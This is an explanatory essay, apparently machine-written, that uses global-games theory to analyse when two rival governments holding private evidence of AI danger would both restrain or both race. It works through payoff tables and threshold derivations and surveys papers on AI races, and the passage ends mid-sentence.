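# Global games and the choice to restrain or race when rival governments hold private evidence of AI danger

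## Why private evidence of danger makes joint restraint hard to predict

A global game is a model in which each player does better by matching what the others do, and each has a private, slightly inaccurate reading of the same underlying quantity. Each player must use that reading to estimate both the true value and what the others have read. Economists developed the model in the early 1990s and have since used it to study currency crises, bank runs and the pricing of debt. The same structure fits two rival governments deciding how fast to develop advanced artificial intelligence when each holds secret evidence that the technology is dangerous.

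Suppose two rival governments each receive a confidential report from their own scientists that the most advanced AI systems may escape control, acting in ways their developers cannot stop. Each government can restrain, by holding back development of these systems, or race, by continuing at full speed. Each would restrain if it were sure that the other would, but neither has seen the other's report. The rival's scientists may have found less to worry about. Or they may have found the same danger, and the rival may race anyway because it doesn't know what this government's scientists found. So a government that is privately convinced of the danger can still have a reason to race. When will both restrain, when will both race, and how strong must the private evidence be to move them from one to the other?

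The case is simplified but plausible. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on the most advanced AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments' shared worries include AI agents that slip out of control, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

### Two investors

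A game, in the technical sense, is a list of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number for how good a result is for a player, with everything that player cares about already counted in. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, a survey of the field, begin with a very small one. Two investors must decide at the same moment, without talking, whether to put money into a project. The project does better if both join. An investor who stays out gets nothing and loses nothing. Writing r for the return when both invest, one investor's payoffs are:

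| | The other invests | The other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | r | r − 1 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

If r is 1.2, investing pays 1.2 if the other investor joins and 0.2 if not, so each should invest whatever the other does. If r is −0.2, investing loses money either way, so both should stay out. When r is between 0 and 1, each investor's best choice depends on what the other does. At r = 0.3, for example, an investor gains 0.3 if the other joins and loses 0.7 if not.

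A player's best response is the choice that gives them the highest payoff, given what the other player does. At r = 0.3, each player's best response is to do what the other does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which every player's choice is a best response to the others', so no player gains by changing their choice alone. If we ignore strategies in which players randomise, this game has two Nash equilibria: both players invest, or both stay out. A game with this pattern is called a coordination game.

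Restraint in AI can follow the same pattern, with the level of danger taking the place of the return. When the danger is slight, each government races whatever its rival does. When it is overwhelming, each restrains regardless, since even a lone racer would risk a catastrophe that harms itself too. In between, each wants to do what the other does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found these three ranges in a much richer model, in which two firms continuously adjust their speed of development and share the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. At low risk, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate risk, both racing and "pacing" (the leader pauses until safety research catches up) are equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. They wrote about companies but think the results might carry over to the United States and China. Their firms all know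 how large the risk is, and the analysis doesn't determine which of the two equilibria occurs in the middle range.

Only some rivalries have a middle range of this kind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) distinguishes four strategic situations between states, and in one of them both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race but fear pausing while the rival races on to a risky victory. That description fits two different games. If each government would race even when certain that the other had stopped, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both race and end up worse off than if neither had, and only an enforceable agreement helps, because racing is best for each side whatever the other does. If certainty that the rival had stopped would be enough to make a government stop too, the game is a coordination game, and doubt about the rival is the only obstacle. The two governments with confidential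 reports are in a coordination game by assumption. Whether real governments are depends on what they would gain by racing alone, and the answer can change as the danger does.

### The better outcome and the safer one

Both investors prefer the outcome where both invest. Game theorists call this outcome payoff-dominant because it is stable and leaves every player better off than the other stable outcome does. One argument for expecting players to reach it is that they know they would agree on it if they could talk, so they can reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, did not find this convincing, because it comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group when the question is what each will do alone.

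Van Damme and Carlsson illustrated this with a bet. You win $10,000 if another person, with whom you cannot communicate, accepts a similar bet, and you lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both accepting is an equilibrium, and it is the better one for both of you. But accepting makes sense only if you think the chance that the other person accepts is above 90 per cent. Van Damme and Carlsson thought that many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the other person beforehand, which suggests that a summit between rival governments may not be enough to secure joint restraint.

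An investor who thinks the other will join with probability p expects to earn r − (1 − p) by investing, so investing is worthwhile when p is above 1 − r. At r = 0.3, the investor must be more than 70 per cent sure that the other will join; at r = 0.7, more than 30 per cent. A player with no idea what the other will do might assume even odds, and the outcome whose action is best at even odds is called risk-dominant. When r is above 0.5, investing is both the better outcome and the risk-dominant one. When r is between 0 and 0.5, both investors would gain if they both invested, but staying out is risk-dominant. Doubt about what the other player will do is called strategic uncertainty, and it is separate from doubt about the project itself.

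John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who developed risk dominance in 1988, still put payoff dominance first when the two conflict, though they knew the justification was shaky. Their theory also started from assumed beliefs about the other player. Even odds are a fair starting point only if a player has some reason to believe them, and private evidence turns out to provide one.

### What each side knows about the other's knowledge

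A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The investors' two equilibria depend on the assumption that r is common knowledge. Morris and Shin trace the multiple outcomes in many economic models to this assumption and a second one, that each player is certain how the others will behave. Together, these assumptions let players coordinate their beliefs and actions perfectly on either outcome.

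A small error in each player's information is enough to break the first assumption. Suppose each investor gets a private estimate of r that is never more than 0.1 from the truth, and both know this. If one investor's estimate is 0.25, the true return must be at least 0.15, so this investor knows the project is worth joining if the other joins too. But the other's estimate may be as low as 0.05, and an investor with that estimate cannot rule out a true return of −0.05, at which investing would lose money even with a partner. The first investor therefore cannot be sure the other knows the project is worth joining together.

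Better estimates postpone the problem but do not remove it. If the errors never exceed 0.01, the first investor knows that the project is sound, knows that the other knows, and knows that the other knows that the first knows. But each additional layer of "knows that" lowers the guaranteed return by 0.02, and after about a dozen layers the guarantee is gone. These higher layers can matter even though nobody consciously reasons that far. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives the classic example, in which two players have any large finite number of such layers and still face a very different strategic situation from players who have common knowledge. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (2026) draws much the same lesson from the literature, that private information can fail to produce coordination however precise it is, because behaviour also depends on beliefs about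 beliefs.

Better science done separately by each government may not be enough to make joint restraint predictable. Each could have an excellent estimate of the danger and still be unsure how dangerous its rival thinks AI is, what the rival believes about that estimate, and whether the rival therefore expects it to race.

### From surprise attack to global games

The worry predates AI and came out of nuclear strategy. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper circulated at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational players could be trapped by their expectations of each other, so that mutual fear built up into war (Schelling, 1958). The paper became a chapter of his 1960 book, *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980, a later printing). The chapter opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a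 gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks that he is. Schelling noted that business partners who suspect each other of planning to run off with the joint funds are in the same position.

In his first model, each side valued peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0 and suffering a surprise attack at −0.5. Each side also had some chance of attacking through madness or accident, and both sides knew both chances. When the chance is 0.2 on each side, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back. When it is 0.8 on each side, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. The outcome switches completely at 0.5. Surprisingly, fear of the other side's fear adds nothing,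 because either someone has a plain reason to strike or everyone can see that nobody has.

Schelling got the spiral he was looking for only when he changed the set-up. In one version, the players act from nervousness, and each becomes more nervous on seeing that the other is. In another, each side has an imperfect warning system that may mistake a seagull for a bomber. A side that fears attack more will set its system to react to less evidence. This makes a false alarm more likely, so the other side has more to fear.

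The first answer depended on both sides openly knowing the basic chances. Schelling made that assumption on purpose, because without it he would have had to state what each side guessed, what each guessed about the other's guess, and so on without end. He wrote that the problem needed a formulation that would generate all these estimates from a few numbers.

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) defines a global game as one in which chance draws the actual game from a class of possible games and each player observes it with some noise. If the players share an understanding of how large the errors tend to be, each can use a single observation to estimate the facts, the other's observation, the other's estimate, and so on at every higher level. Van Damme later linked the result to Schelling's chapter. In 1998 Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the approach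 to speculative currency attacks, and lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe a large applied literature that followed.

### The claim, and how to put it to work

Van Damme and Carlsson proved that small private errors can make the outcome easier to predict in games with two players and two choices. Repeatedly ruling out choices that could never be worth making then leaves each player with a single sensible rule, and as the errors shrink to nothing, that rule picks the risk-dominant outcome. For the investors, the rule is to invest on a reading above 0.5 and otherwise stay out. If the true return is 0.3 and the errors are small, both almost certainly stay out, even though each has good evidence that they would both gain by investing.

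Applied to the two governments, the claim is that each restrains when its reading of the danger is above a certain threshold and races when it is below. Over a range of danger levels below that threshold, both governments race even though both would be better off restraining and each has nearly accurate evidence of this.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating and that states face a trust dilemma in which mutual restraint is both preferable and achievable. Even if this is right, restraint is one of two stable outcomes. Whether governments choose it depends on whether the danger is high enough to persuade a government that is unsure of its rival, which takes more danger than making joint restraint better for both. The paper's remedy, building a mutual understanding of the dangers, fits the theory well because the governments lack shared knowledge.

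The result assumes that the players agree on how their errors arise, but two intelligence services may not. It also treats each government as a single calculating mind, whereas Schelling observed that a government's decision in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room. Its simple prediction applies to games with two players and two choices. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, by Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, extends the result to any number of players and actions. A single outcome still survives, but which one can depend on fine details of the errors.

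Applying the model to real governments first requires estimates of what each side gains by racing alone, what it loses by being left behind, and how much a catastrophe would harm it. These payoffs determine the threshold, which then needs adjusting because real rivals are unequal, can arm against each other, and can choose again next year, and because other states and companies also affect the outcome. Evidence that both sides see, and know the other sees, has a different effect from a secret report and needs to be modeled separately. Without these steps, the model's prediction is too vague to compare with how people play such games for money, or to try on Washington and Beijing.

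## Writing down what each government gains and loses by restraining

A government deciding whether to restrain faces four cases: both sides restrain, both race, it races alone, or it restrains alone. Three quantities are enough to put a number on each case. The gain from racing alone, G, is what a government wins by racing while its rival restrains, such as a military lead or control of new markets. The loss from being left behind, L, is what it loses by restraining while its rival races. G and L exclude the danger, which is measured separately by the danger level, θ (theta), the expected loss to each side from an AI catastrophe if both race. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 10 per cent chance of losing 400 counts as 40.

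If joint restraint is worth 0, one government's payoffs are:

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 0 | −L − θ/2 |
| Race | G − θ/2 | −θ |

The halves come from assuming that each racer contributes half the danger and that a catastrophe harms both sides, whoever causes it. A government that restrains alone therefore removes its own half of the danger but still faces its rival's. If both race, neither gets ahead, so G and L drop out and only the danger is left.

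This example uses G = 10 and L = 30. Nobody has measured these quantities for real governments, but the figures reflect a plausible view that officials would mind falling behind a rival more than they would enjoy pulling ahead. The units are arbitrary, so doubling G, L and θ together does not change either government's choice. If each side would lose 400 in a catastrophe, a danger level of 20 corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe when both race, and a danger level of 60 to a 15 per cent chance.

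### Three ranges of danger

If the rival is going to restrain, a government gets 0 by restraining and 10 − θ/2 by racing, so racing is better when θ is below 20. If the rival is going to race, the government gets −30 − θ/2 by restraining and −θ by racing, so racing is better when θ is below 60. For any G and L, the two switching points are 2G and 2L. Here are the payoffs at three danger levels:

| Danger level | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race |
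|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | −35 | −10 |
| 40 | 0 | −10 | −50 | −40 |
| 70 | 0 | −25 | −65 | −70 |

At a danger level of 10, each government does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival restrains, racing gives 5 and restraining gives 0. If the rival races, racing gives −10 and restraining gives −35. So both race and get −10 each, although both would get 0 if they both restrained. The game is a prisoner's dilemma like this for every danger level θ between 0 and 20. If an enforceable treaty lowered a lone racer's payoff by more than 5, racing alone would be worse than joint restraint at a danger level of 10.

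At a danger level of 70, restraining is better whatever the rival does. If the rival races, a government gets −65 by restraining and −70 by racing too. Game theorists call a choice dominant if it is best whatever the other player does. A dominance region is a range of danger levels in which one choice is dominant. Racing is dominant below 20 and restraining is dominant above 60.

In between, each government does best by matching its rival. At 40, a government that is sure of its rival's restraint will restrain, since racing alone would bring −10. A government that expects its rival to race will race too, since −40 is better than −50. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, and joint restraint is much the better of the two. (Two governments unsure of each other turn out to switch at 40, halfway along this range.)

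The example leaves out any benefit of racing together. Suppose rapid progress by both sides brought each of them new medicines and faster growth worth 5. The payoff from joint racing would then be 5 − θ, and below a danger level of 5 both governments would rather race together than stop together, so there would be no problem to solve. The upper switching point would also rise from 60 to 70. Disagreements about whether a pause is desirable are often about this benefit, which is a separate issue from whether a pause could hold.

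### When getting ahead matters more than falling behind

Swapping the two figures makes G 30 and L 10. A government whose rival restrains will then race until the danger reaches 60, and a government whose rival races will restrain once the danger passes 20. At a danger level of 40, each government does best by doing the opposite of its rival, because racing alone yields 10 and joint restraint yields 0, while restraining alone yields −30 and joint racing yields −40.

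This is the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither side randomises its choice, exactly one side restrains in every stable outcome between 20 and 60. Each side would prefer that the other restrain, so the danger that earlier gave both governments a reason to stop together now gives each a reason to hold out until the other stops.

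A government that learns its rival is frightened of AI becomes more willing to restrain in a coordination game, but more willing to race in chicken, because it expects the rival to give way. In chicken, each side therefore has a motive to hide its alarm and look committed to racing, and exchanging safety findings could make things worse. The argument that private evidence leads both governments to a single threshold relies on each wanting to match the other, so it doesn't apply to chicken.

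Which of the two games applies depends on whether G or L is larger. L might be small if a follower can copy the leader's systems soon after they appear, or enormous if the leader could use its systems to disarm the follower. Most people who write about AI races between states assume something closer to the second case, and the example does too.

### How much danger one racer brings

The upper dominance region exists only because of the halves in the payoff table, which mean that a single racer brings half the danger. If a single racer brought all of it, racing alone would pay 10 − θ, restraining alone would pay −30 − θ, and joint racing would still pay −θ. Against a racing rival, restraining would then be worse than racing by exactly 30, however high θ went, because a government that stopped alone would give up 30 and make nobody safer.

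Joint restraint becomes stable at a danger level of 10 instead of 20, because a government that races alone now faces all the danger it creates. But joint racing is stable at every danger level, so neither government would gain by stopping on its own even if both knew that a catastrophe was almost certain.

More generally, let f be the share of the danger that a lone racer brings. Racing is dominant below G/f and restraining is dominant above L/(1 − f). With G = 10 and L = 30, that gives:

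| Share brought by a lone racer | Racing is dominant below | Restraining is dominant above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40 | 40 |
| 50% | 20 | 60 |
| 90% | 11 | 300 |
| 100% | 10 | never |

At 25 per cent the middle range disappears, and at lower shares the game becomes a game of chicken, even though L is still three times G.

The right share depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If each project could lose control of its own system, two projects are more dangerous than one. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled companies that each add their own part of the hazard, where a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all of them stood to gain. Gan also found that when one company slows to the pace that a common rule would set, its rivals slow only part of the way, so restraint by one achieves much less than the rule would. If the first very powerful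 system determines the outcome, a second project adds little danger. The share is then close to 100 per cent, and a government that stops alone only lets its rival build that system first.

### The case for racing whatever the rival does

The most common argument against a pause is that the rival would not pause, or would cheat. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes two strong versions. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a pact made when superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was close would be very unstable, because either side could easily break out and gain a decisive advantage. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails, because a country can strike back after a nuclear attack but not after a rival secretly builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it. Ash concluded that the logic of deterrence fails unless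 the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 per cent.

Aschenbrenner's point is largely about G, and Ash's is largely about L. Raising G widens the range in which racing is dominant. In the running example, raising L from 30 to 300 leaves the lower switching point at 20 and moves the upper one from 60 to 600. So a greater loss cannot by itself produce a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make a government far more reluctant to trust its rival.

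The post reaches the same conclusion by a different route. Let W be both the gain from winning the race with an AI that stays under control and the loss from a rival winning with one. Let q be the chance that the winner loses control, and let D be the harm if that happens. Racing alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative once q exceeds W/(W + D), so joint restraint is stable above that threshold. The threshold is 50 per cent if D equals W, which is close to Ash's figure, and 10 per cent if D is nine times W.

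That answers the claim that no pact could ever hold, but much of Ash's worry remains. The post assumes that the first superintelligence defeats or prevents every later one, so a lone racer creates all of the danger. Racing is therefore the best reply to a racer at any q short of certainty, and a government that suspects a secret project still has a strong reason to start its own. The post's author accepted that the hard part is verification and assurance. A comment under the post adds that if a losing side's AI could also cause a catastrophe, restraining would be the best choice at the upper end of the range, whatever the rival did. This is the upper dominance region again, and it depends on the same assumption about a second project.

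In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) set out the incentives to accelerate more formally. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. Countries on the same path are equally likely to be first, but a country on the baseline path has a chance x, below one half, of beating an accelerating rival. If either country accelerates, each country's payoff falls by c.

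The gain from accelerating alone, before counting the danger, is (½ − x)(A − B). If A is 50, B is 10 and x is one quarter, the gain is 10. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma when the danger c is below 10 and a coordination game when it is above 10. Subtracting the payoff of joint restraint from every entry in RAND's table gives a version of the running example in which G and L are equal, c replaces θ, and a lone racer brings the whole danger. Because a second racer adds no danger, a country in this model always wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. The RAND researchers concluded that the pressure to accelerate will persist until the two sides have common knowledge of the risks and some way to verify what the other is doing. They acknowledged that the game would change if two accelerating countries brought more danger than one.

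Abraham and colleagues set chicken aside as unrealistic because their payoffs produce it only under odd conditions, such as a reckless path to AGI being a net benefit to society. In the running example, chicken requires only that G be larger than L. The difference again comes from how much danger one racer brings.

Their study includes another version in which AGI may arrive in any period and countries earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Suppose that the gain from accelerating alone is 10 and c is 4, so that the one-off game is a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each period, joint restraint is still stable as long as a country on the baseline path earns about 0.7 more per period than it would by accelerating alone. A prize tempts a government less if it is further away, so the G that matters to a government depends on how soon it thinks the race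 will end.

### Does shared ruin cancel out?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argued that when a catastrophe would kill both sides, its size can have no effect on how cautious they are. In this model, two countries decide when to deploy AGI. The leader pays a cost to deploy and wins a prize if the system proves safe. If it proves unsafe, both countries suffer the same ruin.

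Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that deploying costs 10 and the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If it is safe, the leader wins a prize of 50 and the follower gets nothing. If it is unsafe, each side suffers a ruin of 400. The leader then expects 40 − 80 − 10 = −50 and the follower expects −80. Leading is better by 30, so each country hurries to deploy first, although both would get 0 if nobody deployed. Doubling the ruin to 800 changes the payoffs to −130 and −160, but leading is still better by 30 because the ruin lowers both payoffs equally.

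Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers it runs from 12.5, where leading becomes better than following, to 112.5, where deployment becomes worth the risk. A larger ruin raises only the upper limit, so the region widens as the danger grows.

The running example gives the same result. If a government is certain that exactly one side will race, it compares leading, with a payoff of G − θ/2, with following, with a payoff of −L − θ/2. The difference is G + L, or 40, at every danger level. The algebra is right but leaves out the case in which both wait. Tan defended this omission by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival's acceleration is the default, whereas RAND's countries choose before a race begins.

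So the result depends on what a government expects to happen if it waits. In Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons, a country that doesn't strike first keeps the peace, so the formula for when a first strike is worthwhile includes the full loss from ruin. That formula is identical to the one for when deploying AGI is worth the risk, as long as the follower gets no share of the prize. If waiting meant that the rival also waited, the prospect of ruin would deter governments in both cases. Tan accepted something close to this, namely that a leader able to verify reliably that its rival was years from deployment could stop and weigh the risk properly.

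This also limits Tan's forecast that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would do little to slow the race. Suppose a disaster raises the danger level in the running example from 10 to 30. If each government still expects the other to race, both keep racing, as Tan predicts. But joint restraint, which was not stable at 10, is now stable, and whether the governments reach it depends on what each expects the other to do.

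In Tan's model, greater danger gives a government a stronger reason to get there first if it thinks its own scientists are more careful than its rival's. Suppose each government in the running example believes that its own projects bring only a quarter of the danger and its rival's bring three quarters. The switching points double, from 20 and 60 to 40 and 120. Both governments could then race at danger levels where they would have stopped if each had thought its rival equally careful.

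Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap*, drew the opposite lesson from shared danger. They describe a trust dilemma, which is a coordination game, and claim that a race raises the risks of both great-power war and loss of control. Their conclusion depends on G, the gain from racing alone, being small. If a losing rival might attack rather than submit, much of G disappears. If G is 0, there is no prisoner's dilemma, and joint restraint is stable at any positive danger level. This is a serious reply to Aschenbrenner, because a more decisive prize makes a losing rival more desperate.

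However, the upper switching point depends on L and stays at 60. Between 0 and 60, a government that expects its rival to race still does better by racing.

### Models in which stopping alone can pay

Edward Roussel and colleagues, who wrote *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe a rivalry between two states with four variables. The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a safe win worth 1. Technological uncertainty determines how often the weaker side wins anyway. (They write it as σ, but it has nothing to do with the noise in a government's signal.)

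A state that races accepts a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses and still wins does so safely. The 15 per cent is an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers, whose median forecasts of human extinction were often around 5 per cent. But between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction or a permanent loss of control.

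According to the paper's formulas, if two states are evenly matched, with W = 1 and uncertainty at 0.1, each does better to pause once C is above about 1.6 if its rival pauses, or above about 8.9 if its rival races. These thresholds correspond to 20 and 60 in the running example. Both states race when C is below 1.6, which the paper calls Preemption. Both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes when C is between the two thresholds, which it calls Trust. Both states pause when C is above 8.9, which it calls Safe Harmony.

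The fourth world, Subversion, requires unequal rivals. If the frontrunner has a lead of 0.2 and C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the laggard races because racing is its only chance to win.

Pausing alone can be worthwhile here, though it never is in RAND's model, because a state that pauses while its rival races can still win, and when it wins there is no catastrophe. In an even contest at this level of uncertainty, it wins about 18 per cent of the time, so pausing lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 12. A lone racer therefore creates about 82 per cent of the danger that two racers do. Using that share in the running example raises the upper switching point from 60 to about 164, which would correspond to a 41 per cent chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 400.

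The result also depends on the other inputs. If uncertainty doubles to 0.2, the pausing state wins about 32 per cent of the time, and the two switching points drop to about 0.8 and 2.2. Replacing the 15 per cent with 5 per cent moves them to about 2.9 and 5.2. The range in which both outcomes are stable gets much narrower, because a racer that takes less risk in this model also gains less speed. The model ends when one state succeeds. Roussel and colleagues noted that in reality the loser might still build its own system, which would make each extra project more dangerous and a lone pause more valuable.

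Fudenberg and Koh get an upper region differently. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the risk of disaster depends only on how far the leading firm is ahead of a safety line that rises as safety research progresses, so the laggard adds no danger until it takes the lead. A leader at the safety line can therefore remove all the danger for a while by slowing down, but this lets its rival close the gap.

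Suppose that a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, and that the safety line advances at g, a fraction of the maximum speed of development. Fudenberg and Koh represent the danger of racing by a constant rate of disaster. Joint pacing at the speed of the safety line can be stable only if this rate is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Perpetual racing is stable only if it is at most (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, joint pacing requires a rate of at least 0.5, and perpetual racing requires a rate of at most 1.

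In one of their examples, with a disaster rate of 0.9, a small leader facing a rival that always races gets 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit by racing at once and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up and then racing. Pacing is slightly worse at this rate, but above a rate of 1 a brief slowdown would leave the leader better off. The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β. If a rival's progress did a firm no harm (β = 0), there would be no range in which both outcomes were stable, so β has much the same effect as L.

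Only a firm that is strictly ahead can reduce the danger like this. If the two are level and one stops, the other still advances the frontier at full speed and the danger is just as great. Applied to governments, the result offers some hope that a country with a clear lead in AI would pause on its own if the evidence were bad enough, but much less hope that a country that is level or behind would. Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that a disaster would destroy, and they noted that firms that cared about the wider losses would be more willing to slow down, as governments presumably would be too.

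Secrecy, by contrast, can make joint pacing harder to sustain. In a further version of the model, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before it deploys them, so a firm that secretly stops pacing builds a lead before its rival can respond. When danger is intermediate and the disaster rate has a ceiling, joint pacing holds only if the delay is short. In the running example, a longer delay would raise G. When danger is at or above the upper cutoff, joint pacing can hold however long the delay is.

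### Would any government stop alone?

In all these models except Tan's, enough danger makes joint restraint stable. Tan's comparison leaves out the option of both waiting. The models differ on what a government should do if it is sure that its rival will not stop. A government that stops alone loses L but removes its own share of the danger, (1 − f)θ. If each side would lose K in a catastrophe, the danger level θ can never exceed K, which it reaches when joint racing makes catastrophe certain. So even a government with perfect evidence would stop alone only if L is less than (1 − f)K.

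With K at 400 and each racer bringing half the danger, L must be below 200. If a lone racer brings 82 per cent of the danger, L must be below about 73. No evidence is enough if a lone racer brings all the danger, or if a government's leaders think subordination to the rival would be as bad as the catastrophe. Officials can hold that view sincerely, and some arguments for racing come close to it.

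The argument that private evidence leads both governments to a single threshold for restraint starts from danger levels at which restraint is best even against a racing rival, and works down from there. If no such levels exist, "always race" remains an equilibrium however bad each government's private evidence becomes, and small errors in that evidence don't change this. We therefore need to establish whether any evidence would lead either government to stop alone before asking how much danger it would take for both to stop.

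## Finding the level of danger at which both governments stop

Between danger levels of 20 and 60, each government in the running example does best by matching its rival, so the payoffs alone leave two stable outcomes. To predict a single outcome, the model must also specify what each government knows. Suppose each side's scientists produce one reading of the danger, x = θ + error, where θ is the true level. The errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the two sides' errors are independent. If σ is 5, about two-thirds of readings fall within 5 of the truth. Each government sees only its own reading, and both know σ.

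The model also needs a prior, meaning what the governments believed before any readings arrived. The simplest is a flat prior, which treats every danger level as equally likely. With a flat prior, a government's best estimate of the danger equals its reading, so a reading of 35 gives an estimate of 35. Nobody can spread probability evenly over an unlimited range, but Morris and Shin point out that this doesn't cause a problem, because only the beliefs that governments hold after seeing a reading affect what they do.

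### Even odds at the threshold

Suppose both governments restrain when their reading is above some number k and race when it is below. A government whose reading is exactly k must guess whether its rival's reading is above or below k. The true danger is as likely to be above k as below it, and the rival's error is as likely to push its reading up as down. The government therefore thinks its rival is equally likely to restrain or race. This is true for every k and every size of error, because a government can learn from its reading how dangerous AI is, but not whether its own scientists are more alarmed than its rival's.

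Let q be the probability that the rival races. With G = 10 and L = 30, restraining is better than racing by

θ/2 − 10 − 20q.

Setting q to 0 or 1 gives back the two switching points, 20 and 60. A government at its threshold must be indifferent between restraining and racing, since it would restrain on a slightly higher reading and race on a slightly lower one. Setting q to one half and the expression to zero gives a threshold of 40. For any G and L, the same steps give a threshold of G + L.

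If each side would lose 400 in a catastrophe, a danger level of 40 means a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe when both race. Joint restraint becomes stable at a danger level of 20, which means a 5 per cent chance.

L matters as much as G in this formula, although it has no effect on when joint restraint becomes stable. Raising L from 30 to 300, in the spirit of Ash's argument about a rival's secret superintelligence, lifts the threshold from 40 to 310, or a chance of catastrophe of nearly 78 per cent. Cutting G to 0, in line with Katzke and Futerman's argument about desperate losers, lowers the threshold only to 30. People who want governments to stop at a lower level of danger may therefore achieve more by reducing what a country loses when it falls behind than by arguing that the winner's prize is an illusion.

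The share of the danger that a lone racer brings, f, strongly affects when restraining is dominant but has little effect on the threshold. Restraining removes fθ of the danger if the rival also restrains and (1 − f)θ if the rival races. A government that thinks its rival is equally likely to do either gives these two amounts equal weight, and they add up to θ whatever f is. So when the errors are small, the threshold is close to G + L for any f that leaves the governments in a coordination game. If a lone racer brings 90 per cent of the danger, restraining is dominant only when θ is above 300, but the threshold is still about 40.

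### Ruling out every other rule

This derivation assumed that both governments follow the same threshold rule. A second argument also gives 40 without that assumption. It requires only that neither government makes a choice that is sure to be worse than the alternative, that each knows this about the other, that each knows the other knows it, and so on.

When σ is 5, a government with a reading of 22 would like to restrain if it could count on its rival to do the same. But each reading has its own error, so the government's estimate of the rival's reading is centred on 22 with a standard deviation of σ√2, or about 7.1. There is a 39 per cent chance that the rival's reading is below 20, where racing is dominant. Even if the rival restrained on every reading above 20, restraining would be worse than racing by about 6.8. So the government races too, although it thinks the danger is high enough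 for joint restraint to be stable.

More generally, a government that expects its rival to race below k and restrain above it will restrain only if

x/2 − 10 > 20·Φ((k − x)/(σ√2)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below a point z standard deviations above its average, so Φ(0) is one half. With k at 20 and σ at 5, the condition fails for every reading up to about 26.8, so a sensible government with any of those readings races. Its rival can work this out too, which raises k to 26.8, and solving the condition again gives 31.0. The same reasoning works downwards from 60, where restraining is dominant. A government with a reading of 55 knows that its rival may well have a reading above 60, in which case the rival will restrain, and this makes restraining safe enough at 55.

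| Rounds of reasoning | Race on any reading below | Restrain on any reading above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 |
| 1 | 26.8 | 53.2 |
| 2 | 31.0 | 49.0 |
| 3 | 33.8 | 46.2 |
| 4 | 35.7 | 44.3 |
| 8 | 39.0 | 41.0 |

Each round closes roughly a third of the remaining gap. The two columns can settle only where x equals k. At that point Φ is one half, so the condition becomes x/2 − 10 = 10, which gives x = 40. In the limit, the only remaining rule is to race below 40 and restrain above it.

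The argument also eliminates irregular rules, such as racing on readings between 45 and 47 and restraining on everything else above 30. A government is more willing to race when it expects its rival to race on more readings. Every rule left after each round therefore lies between the most cautious and the least cautious ones, and both of those converge to a threshold of 40.

### Racing at a danger level of 30

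Suppose the true danger level is 30. Joint restraint is stable at that level, and neither government would lose anything under it. But when σ is 5, each government's reading is below 40 about 98 per cent of the time, so in about 95 per cent of cases both race and each loses 30.

Close to the threshold the governments can also end up doing different things. Since their errors are unrelated, the chances follow from multiplying:

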